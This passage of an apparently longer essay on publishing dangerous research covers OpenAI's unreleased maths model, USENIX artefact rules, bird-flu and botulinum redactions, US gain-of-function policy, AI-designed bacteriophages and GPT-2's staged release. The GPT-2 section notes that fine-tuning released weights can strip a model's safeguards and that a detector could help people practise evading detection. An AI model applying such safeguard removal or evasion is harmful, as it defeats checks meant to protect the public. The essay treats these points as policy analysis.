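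Only 127 of the 372 solved problems came with such formal proofs at release, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Human readers need to check the other 245, and many of the papers run to more than 100 pages. If each result took one specialist a month, the backlog would take about 20 years of specialist work. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). thezvi (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the three came from a group without Lean proofs. Whatever internal checks OpenAI did had missed the error, which stayed public for a day.

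OpenAI also claimed in the release that the model solved nearly all these problems alone, from a single prompt each. Nobody outside the company can reproduce this. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others replicate the results (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). As with the Jacobian counterexample, the lack of replication does not affect whether the proofs are correct.

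Mathematicians had told OpenAI what information they wanted. Nine of them formed the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) after OpenAI approached some of them about an advisory board. The group chose to remain independent and unpaid, and it has no power over any company's decisions. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) sets out AGMAI's requests, which followed a survey that drew more than 600 replies. The table compares some of these requests with what OpenAI did, drawing on press accounts including IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

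| AGMAI asked for | OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The model's name | No name |
| The prompts | Not released, though commentators have quoted a few lines |
| A summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Summaries for 10 of the 372 groups |
| The time and cost of each result | An overall average |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | 127 at release, with more promised |
| The number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | The total attempted, but not which ones failed |
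| A repository that no AI company controls | Its own repository on GitHub, a code-hosting site |

The most important omission for judging the model is a list of the problems it failed to solve. Dividing 372 by 4,000, which gives about 9 percent, doesn't yield the model's success rate, because OpenAI published only results it considered significant and may have left out easier successes. Without a list of failures, readers can't tell whether the model fails on particular kinds of problem or more or less at random. OpenAI could have published that list without releasing the model.

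OpenAI says it is working to release the model responsibly but has given no date, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The delay needn't imply special danger. The company began training the model only on 28 August (OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*), less than six weeks before publishing the manuscripts, and companies routinely test new products for longer than that.

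### Who loses when results stay closed

AGMAI's main request was that companies stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other scientists can't use. Its members fear a two-tier system in which AI laboratories advance faster than everyone else, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. Hammersley similarly complained in August that the best models are available only to a select few researchers, often inside the companies that built them. Publishing the theorems does little about this, because university researchers still can't use the models to produce more.

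The concentration of power is a good objection to keeping a tool private indefinitely, but it doesn't show that everyone should have the tool. A company can share power over a dangerous program by letting outside scientists choose some of the problems or run the tests themselves. Publishing a method can also fail to spread power, because a laboratory with enormous computing resources gains more from it than a small college does. Openness also didn't settle concerns about power for the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies. It called OpenAI's release of more than 700 files at once a demonstration of power, not of scholarship, and objected that the company could produce manuscripts faster than anyone could read them.

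Poorer institutions have a more specific complaint, which is that gatekeepers such as IBBIS find it easiest to vouch for people at famous universities. Smith and Sandbrink accept that using an institution's track record may conflict with fair access, and note that researchers have criticised an American genetics database for making its application process needlessly difficult. A talented virologist at a small university may give up on such an application because, unlike at a large university, there is no office to help complete it.

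They also argue that restricted access sometimes helps such researchers, because published code is often hard to run without specialist skills and expensive computers, whereas a program on someone else's website needs only an internet connection. A biologist in a poorly funded laboratory could use AlphaFold 3's website on the day it opened, but might have been unable to run the code if DeepMind had released it. This argument holds for people who want predictions, but not for those who want to check the program, adapt it or build a competitor, and an owner can close a website at any time. For restricted data, a gatekeeper could reduce the unfairness by judging the project and the applicant's supervision instead of the university's name, though this would take more work.

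Smith and Sandbrink warn that secrecy can also hide bad work, since researchers who have fabricated data or kept poor records might invent a security concern to avoid sharing them. They argue that every alternative to public sharing should include verification, perhaps by referees who see the full material in confidence. A fabricator would then gain little from claiming an exception, because he would still have to show somebody his data. This would mean more work for referees, so they propose that funders with an interest in biosecurity pay specialists to do it. Confidential review would also have helped with AlphaFold 3. Dunbrack could have tested the code without anyone publishing it, and the public would have had one independent opinion of the program six months earlier.

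### How one conference handles exceptions

Computer-security researchers have tried to write this kind of verification into their publication rules. The USENIX Security Symposium, one of the field's leading conferences, receives many papers describing new attacks. For its 2025 meeting, it introduced a rule that authors should make their artefacts (the code, datasets, models and scripts behind a paper) publicly available or explain why they cannot (USENIX, *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers*, 2024).

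For 2026 the USENIX conference required authors to share artefacts when they submitted a paper. The rules gave three examples of acceptable reasons for an exception: licensing restrictions, harm to the people studied, and the danger that attackers would use a method before defences were in place. Under its guidance on artefacts, USENIX still expected authors to publish everything else, so a team could not use one dangerous exploit as a reason to withhold harmless data. The organisers would reject even a conditionally accepted paper if its authors withheld artefacts without a satisfactory reason.

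USENIX's preliminary rules for August 2027 are milder in tone and "encourage" authors to release their artefacts as far as confidentiality and "industry protections" permit. Every submission must still include an appendix that describes the artefacts or explains their absence, and acceptance still depends on the authors publishing whatever can be made public.

A change in the 2027 rules makes withheld work easier to check. Under the 2026 rules, a paper could be accepted only if any artefact its authors gave the referees stayed publicly available, so a team with a dangerous program had a reason not to show it to them. In 2027 authors can submit the program, state in the appendix that it will not become public, and have the assigned referees examine it under the same confidentiality as the manuscript. Independent referees can then see the evidence, as Smith and Sandbrink wanted, although the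 public cannot.

The ethics appendix, where authors discuss the harm their work might do, was compulsory in 2026 and is now only strongly encouraged, which also works against caution. Referees will still consider ethics and can reject a paper on those grounds. But authors must justify in writing any decision to withhold a file, and may not have to write anything about the dangers of a new attack they want to publish unless a referee asks.

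The newer wording also makes exceptions less clearly temporary. The 2026 rules allowed authors to withhold an attack until defences were deployed, which implied that they would release it afterwards. The 2027 rules mention only "adversarial risk", with no end point, and neither version sets a date for reconsidering an exception. Authors can also request an embargo on the paper itself until the conference opens on 11 August 2027. Those in the first round could keep a paper unpublished for almost seven months after the final version is due on 14 January, more than twice the 90 days that Project Zero gives a company to repair a flaw.

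## How the life sciences handle dangerous results

Since 2001, biologists and governments have moved much of the decision about dangerous research from the finished paper to the proposal for the experiment. USENIX referees first hear of a dangerous program when its authors submit a paper, but in biology that is often too late to do much. By then, a virologist already has the dangerous virus in a freezer, her students know how to make it, and she may have described it at a conference. Some scientists now also want to control the data from which AI models could learn to design a virus.

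### Two alarming papers and a list of experiments

In 2001, Australian researchers reported in the *Journal of Virology* that a mousepox virus they had altered in the hope of making mice infertile had unexpectedly killed the mice, including some they had vaccinated. They had been looking for a way to control mouse plagues. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox, so the paper caused alarm well beyond pest control. The researchers had hesitated before publishing and decided that other people needed the warning.

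A year later, Eckard Wimmer's group at Stony Brook reported in *Science* that it had built poliovirus from scratch, using a genome sequence published by others. Wimmer wanted to show that eradicating a virus no longer guarantees that it is gone for good. Critics replied that virologists already knew this, and some members of Congress attacked *Science* for printing the paper.

The whole aim of the polio project was to make the virus, so anyone who read the plan could have asked whether it was wise. Reviewers might have stopped that project at the planning stage, but they would probably have approved the mousepox project, because its result surprised even the researchers.

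In February 2003, the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and other journals issued a joint statement on screening papers. They agreed that an editor who thinks a paper would do more harm than good should have it changed or reject it. They also insisted that papers contain enough detail for others to reproduce the work. They gave no rule for cases where that detail is the dangerous part, so each editor would have to decide.

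In 2004 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report after the geneticist who chaired the committee. The report listed seven kinds of experiment that deserve review before anyone does them: those that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a microbe resistant to useful drugs, make it more harmful, help it spread, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or make it easier to use as a weapon. The committee wanted university biosafety committees, which already reviewed genetic engineering, to look at such plans first. It left decisions about publication to scientists and journals.

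The committee also proposed an advisory board of scientists and security experts, and the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2004. The following year the board supported full publication of a paper on the reconstructed 1918 flu virus. But the government didn't make the review of research proposals compulsory, so when two laboratories began altering bird flu, nobody had to ask them in advance what they would do with a worrying result.

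### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people. Nearly 60 percent of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it by early 2012 had died, though uncounted mild cases may make this figure too high. The virus had hardly ever passed from one person to another. Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread easily between people. With funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), both produced altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, the animals flu researchers most often use as stand-ins for people.

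Fouchier described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had submitted his to *Nature*. The American government asked the NSABB to review both. On 20 December the government announced that the board had unanimously recommended publishing the conclusions without the methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board had never made such a recommendation before. The journals agreed to wait while the government worked out how to get the missing details to the people who needed them.

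#### What each side argued

The board based its case on the scale of the possible disaster and the lack of a ready remedy. A pandemic flu virus can cross the world in weeks, but a new vaccine takes months to make. Most readers of the two journals did not need to know the method to understand the warning that H5N1 might be able to spread between mammals. The board concluded that the details would help a small number of flu specialists and public health officials, who could get them privately.

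Fouchier, Kawaoka and many other virologists answered that officials watching for a pandemic needed to know which genetic changes to look for in samples from farms and markets. They thought such a virus was more likely to come from nature than from a terrorist. They also doubted that redaction would stop a skilled virologist, who could work out much of the method from the summary. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, they thought almost no one was in the Goldilocks zone, because the few people able to repeat the work hardly needed the full method.

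Their opponents replied that the surveillance argument relied on a system that didn't exist. Laboratories in countries with outbreaks often sequenced samples weeks or months after collecting them, if at all. A change that helps one strain spread may also do nothing in another. Critics feared accidents too, because publishing a method invites other laboratories to repeat the work. If, for example, each laboratory had a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of letting the virus out, the chance of at least one escape in ten years would be about 3 percent with three laboratories and about 26 percent with thirty. Arguments about terrorists' skill don't address this risk, because accidents don't require bad intentions.

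In January 2012, 39 leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of work. The pause lasted a year, partly because governments needed the time to write rules. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reported the new American rules a month after the pause ended.

#### Why redaction failed

The board had recommended redacted versions of the papers for everyone and full versions for the few who needed them. No system for sharing the full versions could be set up in time. Somebody had to keep the full papers, decide who qualified to read them, and make sure those readers didn't pass them on. Many of the people with the best claim to see them worked in countries such as Indonesia, Vietnam and Egypt, where H5N1 was killing people and poultry. Indonesia had already quarrelled with richer countries over flu samples, because it supplied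 viruses and thought others got the benefits. Letting American officials choose the readers would have made that quarrel worse.

The law also made partial secrecy difficult. A partly secret paper could lose its exemption from export controls, so sending its details to a foreign laboratory might need a licence. Officials also worried that people could use freedom-of-information law to request unclassified papers that the government held. In February 2012, the World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva, most of them flu researchers or health officials. They concluded that nobody could set up a workable system soon, and that the journals should delay both papers and then publish them in full. In any case, the details had already reached referees, co-authors and colleagues.

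The failed attempt in 2012 to create a system of controlled access began only after the flu papers were finished and newspapers had heard of them, so it doesn't show that redaction can't work in biology. IBBIS, the organisation that now holds the restricted data on redesigned toxins, did not yet exist. The flu researchers also had a few months to prepare, while Microsoft's team spent two years preparing for publication.

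#### The votes, the licence and publication

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions of the papers. By then Fouchier had made clear that ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die, contrary to what many people had believed from earlier reports. The board voted 18 to 0 for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after some further clarification. A rule allowing any single member to veto publication would have blocked Fouchier's paper. The majority said that the revised papers did not appear to enable immediate misuse, and that new evidence had strengthened the case that the research would benefit surveillance.

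Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained in a letter to the NIH that officials had chosen the speakers and agenda to produce that result. His complaint deserves some weight, since the NIH had paid for the experiments and ran the board's meetings. But two rounds of review did at least make the authors explain their results more carefully, and that explanation changed some minds.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. The Dutch government held that Fouchier needed a licence to send his manuscript to an American journal, because it considered this an export of sensitive technology under European rules. He applied under protest and received the licence in late April, and *Science* published his paper in June. His employer challenged the licence requirement in court. In 2013 a Dutch court ruled that the government had been right to demand a licence, since the exemption for basic scientific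 research did not cover the paper. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling the main question, so European virologists still can't be sure whether they need permission to publish such papers.

Public health laboratories used such findings. In 2012, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled a list of genetic changes in H5N1 for laboratories to watch for. Nobody is known to have used either paper to cause harm. Neither fact settles who was right, because the list may not have changed how anyone responds to an outbreak, and even if the papers created a small annual chance of catastrophe, fourteen years would most likely have passed without one.

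### The toxin that already had an antidote

Another paper did appear in redacted form, and outsiders later found a mistake in the reasons for the redaction. In October 2013, Stephen Arnon and Jason Barash of California's public health department reported in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* that they had found a new type of botulinum toxin in a sick infant. Botulinum is among the most poisonous substances known, and doctors treat the poisoning with antitoxins that each work against particular types. The team believed that no existing antitoxin would work against the new one. After consulting federal agencies, the team and the journal's editors published the discovery without the toxin's gene sequence, which they intended to release once a treatment was available.

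The redaction was well made. The researchers left out only the sequence, which a reader could not guess. They said what they had left out and why, and named a condition for releasing it. They also faced a much smaller version of the problem that the flu researchers could not solve, because few people needed the sequence immediately.

But in 2015, a team led by the CDC reported that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that a standard antitoxin neutralised it. The danger that justified secrecy had therefore been much smaller than the authors believed, and the correction took about twenty months to appear in print.

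It is hard to say how much of the delay the secrecy caused. Releasing the sequence wouldn't have been enough to test an antitoxin, which requires a sample of the toxin or the bacterium. But specialists who compared the sequence with known toxins might have suspected the mistake earlier and pressed for the test. The decision to withhold the sequence also rested entirely on the claim that there was no treatment, and it made that claim harder for outsiders to check. Anyone who plans to withhold a result should therefore first give an independent person whatever is needed to test the reason for withholding it.

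The mistake did little harm. It delayed some researchers, and for a while doctors may have worried about a poison they could already treat. Publishing the sequence could have done far more damage if the poison had been untreatable, so the case doesn't show that it should have been published in 2013, only that someone needs to keep checking whether a redaction is still justified.

### From reviewing projects to banning them

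The US government issued its first general policy on such research on 29 March 2012, the first day of the NSABB's second meeting on the flu papers. Agencies had to review projects they funded on 15 dangerous agents if the work fell into one of seven categories similar to those in the Fink report. They could then require a plan to reduce the risk. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2012), they could classify the research or stop funding it if milder measures were not enough.

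New funding rules followed in February 2013. Malakoff and Enserink (2013), in *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science*, described them as a direct response to the H5N1 controversy and reported that some advocates of tougher oversight were still unhappy. In September 2014, the government made universities responsible as well. According to The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released*, scientists working with any of the 15 agents had to tell their institutions about potential misuse, and the institutions had to assess it. In 2017, another policy dealt with pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

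In May 2024, the White House merged these rules and extended them to more kinds of experiment, though the new policy was narrower than an earlier proposal, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024) for the *New York Times*. He marked it down because the public would get little detail about the risky projects.

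The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous, and to replace the policy within 120 days. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, but other scientists thought its wording was so vague that it could cover useful, low-risk research.

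On 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, the United States Government (2026) issued its replacement policy for "stopping high-risk life sciences research", which supersedes the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has campaigned against dangerous gain-of-function experiments and broadly welcomed the policy, points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of its categories go back to the Fink report. The table compares the two lists.

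| Fink report, 2004: review first | Policy of 2026: no federal money |
|---|---|
| Make a vaccine ineffective | Disrupt immunity or a vaccine's effect |
| Make an agent resistant to useful drugs | Make it resistant to prevention or treatment |
| Help it escape detection | The same, grouped with drug resistance |
| Make it more harmful | Make it more harmful, including "mirror organisms" |
| Help it spread | Make it more stable or easier to spread |
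| Change which species it infects | Change which species or tissues it infects |
| Make it easier to use as a weapon | No separate category |
| Not listed | Make a population more susceptible to it |
| Not listed | Recreate an extinct or eradicated agent |

Mirror organisms are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. Nobody has made one.

The lists of experiments that raise concern have changed less in 22 years than the consequences of being listed. The Fink committee wanted someone to review these experiments before they began. The US government now refuses to fund them if they could also have "significant negative societal consequences", so it could not fund the H5N1 experiments today. The ban covers any biological agent, whereas earlier policies relied on lists of named agents. It doesn't cover privately funded work, and the government says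 that extending it to such work would take further legislation.

#### How a proposal is judged

A scientist who applies for federal money must state in writing whether her project is dangerous gain-of-function research or might become so. If so, she and a committee at her university weigh its risks and benefits, and a new independent board makes a recommendation to the funding agency, normally within 90 days. The board must find that the project can avoid the banned outcomes. A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly produces a banned outcome must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. This last rule would have applied to the mousepox team, since nobody reading their proposal would have expected a dangerous result.

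Penalties for a university or scientist who fails to comply include losing current grants and up to five years without new ones. The new board may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is harmless. If it chose them at random, a researcher who wrongly described three proposals as harmless would have at least a 42 percent chance of avoiding an audit (0.75³), although the funding agency would also read all three. The threat of losing five years' funding may do more than the audits to keep people honest, or it may lead anxious universities to send the board even harmless projects that involve viruses.

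Under the policy, concerns about publication also arise earlier, when scientists assess a proposal. They must consider informational risks, and the policy's definition of negative consequences can include an "information hazard". An agency could therefore refuse to fund an experiment because of what readers might learn from it, before there is a paper to redact. This avoids the difficulties of 2012, but the people who would have benefited from the result will not know what the experiment could have shown.

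When work goes ahead, the government leaves publication largely to the journals. Its plan for reducing a project's risks can require the authors to warn a journal before submitting the paper. Editors "should consider" a procedure for reviewing such manuscripts, but they face no penalty if they don't.

#### Objections to the ban

CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports the main objection from microbiologists. The American Society for Microbiology thinks the categories are so broad that ending work in them would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, would rather spend money on safer laboratories and better training. That would reduce accidents, but it would not stop a reader from misusing the published result.

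Some people who wanted tighter rules are also uneasy. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch as saying that the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". The main difficulty is the condition about consequences. Changing which species a virus infects is on the list, yet scientists routinely adapt human viruses to mice to test drugs. Whether such a study is banned depends on how harmful the result could be. The government's definition, roughly a "substantially negative outcome" for health, farming, the economy or security, leaves much to the judgment of whoever applies it.

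The projects already on hold give some reason for concern. About half of the 40 that the government had paused since 2025 involve tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, says in the same article that the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. She is speculating about the motive, but a two-year pause can force a small laboratory to close whatever the reason for it. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects on hold until the agency issues detailed guidance, due by mid-November 2026, and the new board is in place.

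### How often journals stop a paper

Journals have rarely used the power that their editors claimed in 2003. David Resnik and colleagues surveyed biomedical journals and found that fewer than 8 percent of the 155 that replied had a written policy on dual-use research. About 6 percent had reviewed any such paper in the previous five years. More journals probably have policies now, because the survey appeared in 2011, just before the H5N1 dispute made large publishers think about the subject.

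Almost all the well-known cases ended in publication, either in full after a delay, like the flu and milk papers, or with some details withheld, like the papers on botulinum, drug-design software and redesigned toxins.

Famous cases are a biased sample, though, because papers that editors reject or authors never submit leave no public trace. Government checks provide a little more evidence. In about 2014, officials reviewed a few hundred projects on the 15 listed agents and found a handful that needed special attention, according to the Washington Examiner's *US issues new rules for university germ research*. If dangerous projects are that uncommon even in research on the most dangerous microbes, they must be very rare in biology as a whole.

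Screening papers is harder than it sounds because dangerous ones are rare. Suppose a journal receives 10,000 papers a year, two of them dangerous. If its staff catch 90 percent of dangerous papers and wrongly flag 1 percent of harmless ones, they will flag about 102 papers, of which fewer than two, on average, will be dangerous. Specialists then have to read all 102, which a rich journal can afford but most can't. Funding agencies have the same problem, but they can at least ask for changes before the experiment begins.

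### Viruses designed by AI

A study published in *Science* on 6 August 2026 tested these arrangements with a new kind of result. Brian Hie of Stanford University and the Arc Institute and his colleagues used AI models trained on genetic sequences to design complete virus genomes. The viruses were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria, not people, and which doctors hope to use against antibiotic-resistant infections. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports that the team assembled 285 of the designs and that 16 of them, about 6 percent, produced working viruses.

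The authors took their main precautions before they had anything to publish. They kept to viruses that attack bacteria, tested them on a harmless strain, and used models whose developers had excluded viruses that infect people, animals or plants from the training data, according to Watson's *KI-generierte Viren funktionieren im Labor*. They advised other teams to consult safety specialists throughout a project and to consider similar data exclusions, according to 张 (2026), in *AI首次从零生成功能性病毒，此类技术带来的生物安全问题不容忽视*.

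They otherwise disclosed their work openly. They had posted it as a preprint in 2025, almost a year before *Science* published it, so redaction by the journal would have achieved little. *Science* did draw attention to the risk by printing a commentary in which Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins warned that no rules yet ensure the safe handling of AI-designed viruses.

Publishing was reasonable because the viruses threaten only bacteria. They are also more than 90 percent similar to known viruses, according to Scientific American. It is uncomfortable that a model can design a whole working virus, but nobody can report the medical advance without revealing this. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, calls for several layers of defence before anyone uses such a capability as a weapon. Scientific American notes that the safety measures in this study were largely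 voluntary, so they offer no protection against teams that don't adopt them.

The American policy of July 2026 does not make them compulsory. It applies when a federally funded scientist plans to build a computer-designed agent that would fall into one of the seven categories. Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. The White House will instead convene a group to watch developments in AI and biology. The exemption spares thousands of harmless modelling projects from review, but leaves a developer free to train a model on the sequences that Hie's team avoided and release it.

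### Restricting data instead of papers

A February 2026 proposal in *Science* had already addressed that gap. More than 100 researchers, from Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Stanford and other universities, endorsed its limits on public access to a "narrow band" of new pathogen data, Newsmax reports. They compared these limits with the rules for medical records, which researchers can apply to use but cannot download anonymously. Most biological data would stay open.

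They worry most about data that link a virus's genes to what it does, such as how easily it spreads or escapes the immune system. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) explains the concern that a model trained on such data could make it easier to create dangerous pathogens. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that some developers had chosen not to train on virus data at all. But as long as the data are public, someone else can train a released model on what its developers left out. Restricting the data would therefore make precautions like those of Hie's team harder to undo.

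Restricting new data leaves the data already published available to anyone. Wain-Hobson complains that recipes for dangerous pathogens have been online for 14 years, counting from the H5N1 papers, and that American taxpayers paid for them. How much this matters depends on how fast the data grow. If scientists have already published 1,000 dangerous datasets and produce 100 more a year, then after five years of restriction a model could still be trained on two-thirds of the total. If they produce 1,000 more a year, it could be trained on only one-sixth. The proposal is stronger because biologists are producing data ever faster, and because a government can lift a restriction later but can't recall a file once it is public.

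There is no agreement on which datasets belong in the narrow band. Pannu concedes that developers have no expert-backed framework for identifying risky data, so each of them guesses. A cautious agency could keep widening the band, as critics fear officials will do with the categories in the July policy. The authors also want governments to preserve access for researchers in poorer institutions and countries, though staffing an office to answer their applications is harder than promising access.

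Restrictions also have to work across borders. If ten countries have laboratories that produce such data and one of them lets its scientists post everything, the public collection will keep growing. The unilateralist's curse applies to datasets as well as papers, although one country's share of the data helps a model less than a single paper helps someone who needs only one recipe.

A more sceptical reply is that the laboratory work is harder than the design. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) points out that AI-enabled biology still requires a lot of manual laboratory work. An analysis by the research groups SecureBio and RAND, listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, found that chatbots had often given novices wrong advice in a 2025 laboratory study. These are good reasons to doubt that a beginner could soon make a dangerous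 virus. They are less reassuring about trained virologists, who already have the laboratory skills and might lack only the design. Pannu doesn't claim to know when models will become good enough. She argues that AI's progress has repeatedly surprised experts, and that preparing early has little downside if the restriction stays narrow.

Inglesby and Hanke would put the control later, at the point where someone orders synthetic genetic material. They want the law to require companies to screen these orders, so that safety no longer depends on each company's goodwill. By November 2026 the United States had announced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which drew what *Science* called "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts. Unlike secrecy, screening works even when the dangerous information is public. But it has to recognise dangerous sequences that nobody has seen before, and AI can make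 that difficult, as the redesigned toxins showed.

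## Rules and practice for publishing AI research

When a virologist publishes a method, readers still need a laboratory to use it. AI researchers can publish the finished product itself, because a trained model is a computer file that anyone can copy. They can also publish much less, because an AI project produces several things that its owners can release separately.

### What an AI project can release

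Developers train a model by running many examples through it and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights are usually the most expensive part to produce, but they are easy to use once they exist.

| Released part | What other people can do with it | What they still need |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Try to develop it themselves | Skill, code, data and computing power |
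| Paper | Check the reasoning and try to rebuild the model | Code, data and computing power |
| Code | Train a model of the same design | Data and computing power |
| Training data | Study what the model learned from, or train another | Code and computing power |
| Weights | Run the model privately and alter it | A suitable computer and ordinary software |
| Access to a running model | Send it requests and read the answers | An account |

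Access to a running model is the only item in the table that an owner can take back. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious customers and close their accounts. People who have the weights can run the model without being monitored. They can also fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples), which can remove its safeguards. Their copies still work if the company deletes the original. The largest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has 1.5 billion weights. At four bytes each, they take up about six gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick.

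Weights can also leak before their owner means to release them. In 2022, Stability AI gave people access to a running version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before releasing the weights. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, Crootof (2019) points out that researchers can release a withheld result later but can't take it back once it is out. This is a good reason to wait when nobody knows how much harm a result could do. She also warns that a strict version of the argument would hold back useful technology, because nobody can predict every misuse. Staged release is a compromise in which a developer releases less capable versions of a model first and watches for misuse before releasing stronger ones.

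### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI tried staged release with GPT-2, which it introduced on 14 February in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It had trained the model on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. Given two sentences about unicorns living in the Andes, GPT-2 wrote a coherent nine-paragraph news story. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others online or mass-produce abuse and spam.

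OpenAI published a technical paper on GPT-2, the smallest of the model's four versions, and text-generation code. It withheld the training code, the dataset and the weights of the three larger versions. OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some other groups could reproduce the model, but hoped the delay would give AI researchers time to discuss the consequences.

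*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives OpenAI's account of the next nine months. The company released a larger version of GPT-2 every few months and meanwhile let four outside research groups study the versions it was still withholding. One group, at Cornell University, asked people to rate how credible GPT-2's writing was.

| Month of release | Weights | Credibility score out of 10 |
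|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | None given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The last step added only 0.19 points, which made OpenAI more inclined to take it. This reasoning is partly sound, because anyone who wanted to write fake news could already use the August version. But it could also justify a long series of small steps that add up to a large one, and it does not show that the August release was safe. In an earlier Cornell test, 72 percent of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had chosen the samples, as a propagandist might.

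OpenAI also built a program to detect GPT-2's writing, and it was right about 95 percent of the time. But suppose that one article in 100 comes from a machine and the detector classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly. Out of 10,000 articles, it would flag 95 of the 100 that a machine wrote and 495 that people wrote, so about five out of six flagged articles would be the work of people. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need to be right at least 99.9 percent of the time. It released the detector anyway to help other researchers, though it acknowledged that people could use it to practise evading detection.

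The evidence on misuse was more reassuring but harder to interpret. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI watched public websites and forums where such groups organise, and found people discussing misuse of the model but no sign that they were doing it. Most seemed to lack the skill. However, Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

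Finding no misuse under these conditions is only weak evidence that none occurred. Suppose someone in February put the chance of serious misuse by November at 20 percent, and the chance that OpenAI's monitoring would detect it if it occurred at 30 percent. Finding nothing should lower the first estimate only to about 15 percent, or (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8).

#### Whether OpenAI wanted publicity

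Some critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to get attention, and others suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI". In February 2019, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) complained that a few journalists had been able to try the full model before its release while academics could not. This led to headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse", and independent experts could not tell whether they were justified. The EFF did not consider OpenAI's published list of general risks a rigorous assessment. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended withholding the model, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that developers have to consider how people will misuse what they release.

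OpenAI got publicity, which may have done some harm. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the talk of misuse on forums to the media coverage, and say the talk had declined by mid-May. In Bostrom's terms, the announcement created an attention hazard that a quieter one might have avoided. But publicity is unlikely to have been OpenAI's only aim, because it spent nine months collecting evidence, published findings that made its own release look risky, and then gave the model away. OpenAI also did much of what Crootof thinks can answer suspicions of this kind, which is to explain what a system can do and why it is being withheld, so that other people can judge the excuse.

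The EFF had a better objection to the phrase "responsible disclosure", another name for coordinated disclosure in computer security. A software maker can issue a fix for a flaw, but nobody can issue one for people's willingness to believe a plausible news story. The EFF also objected that OpenAI had given no date for a full release, but this mattered less because the full release came within the year. Researchers learned a good deal about the problem during the delay but did not solve it.

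#### What other groups did

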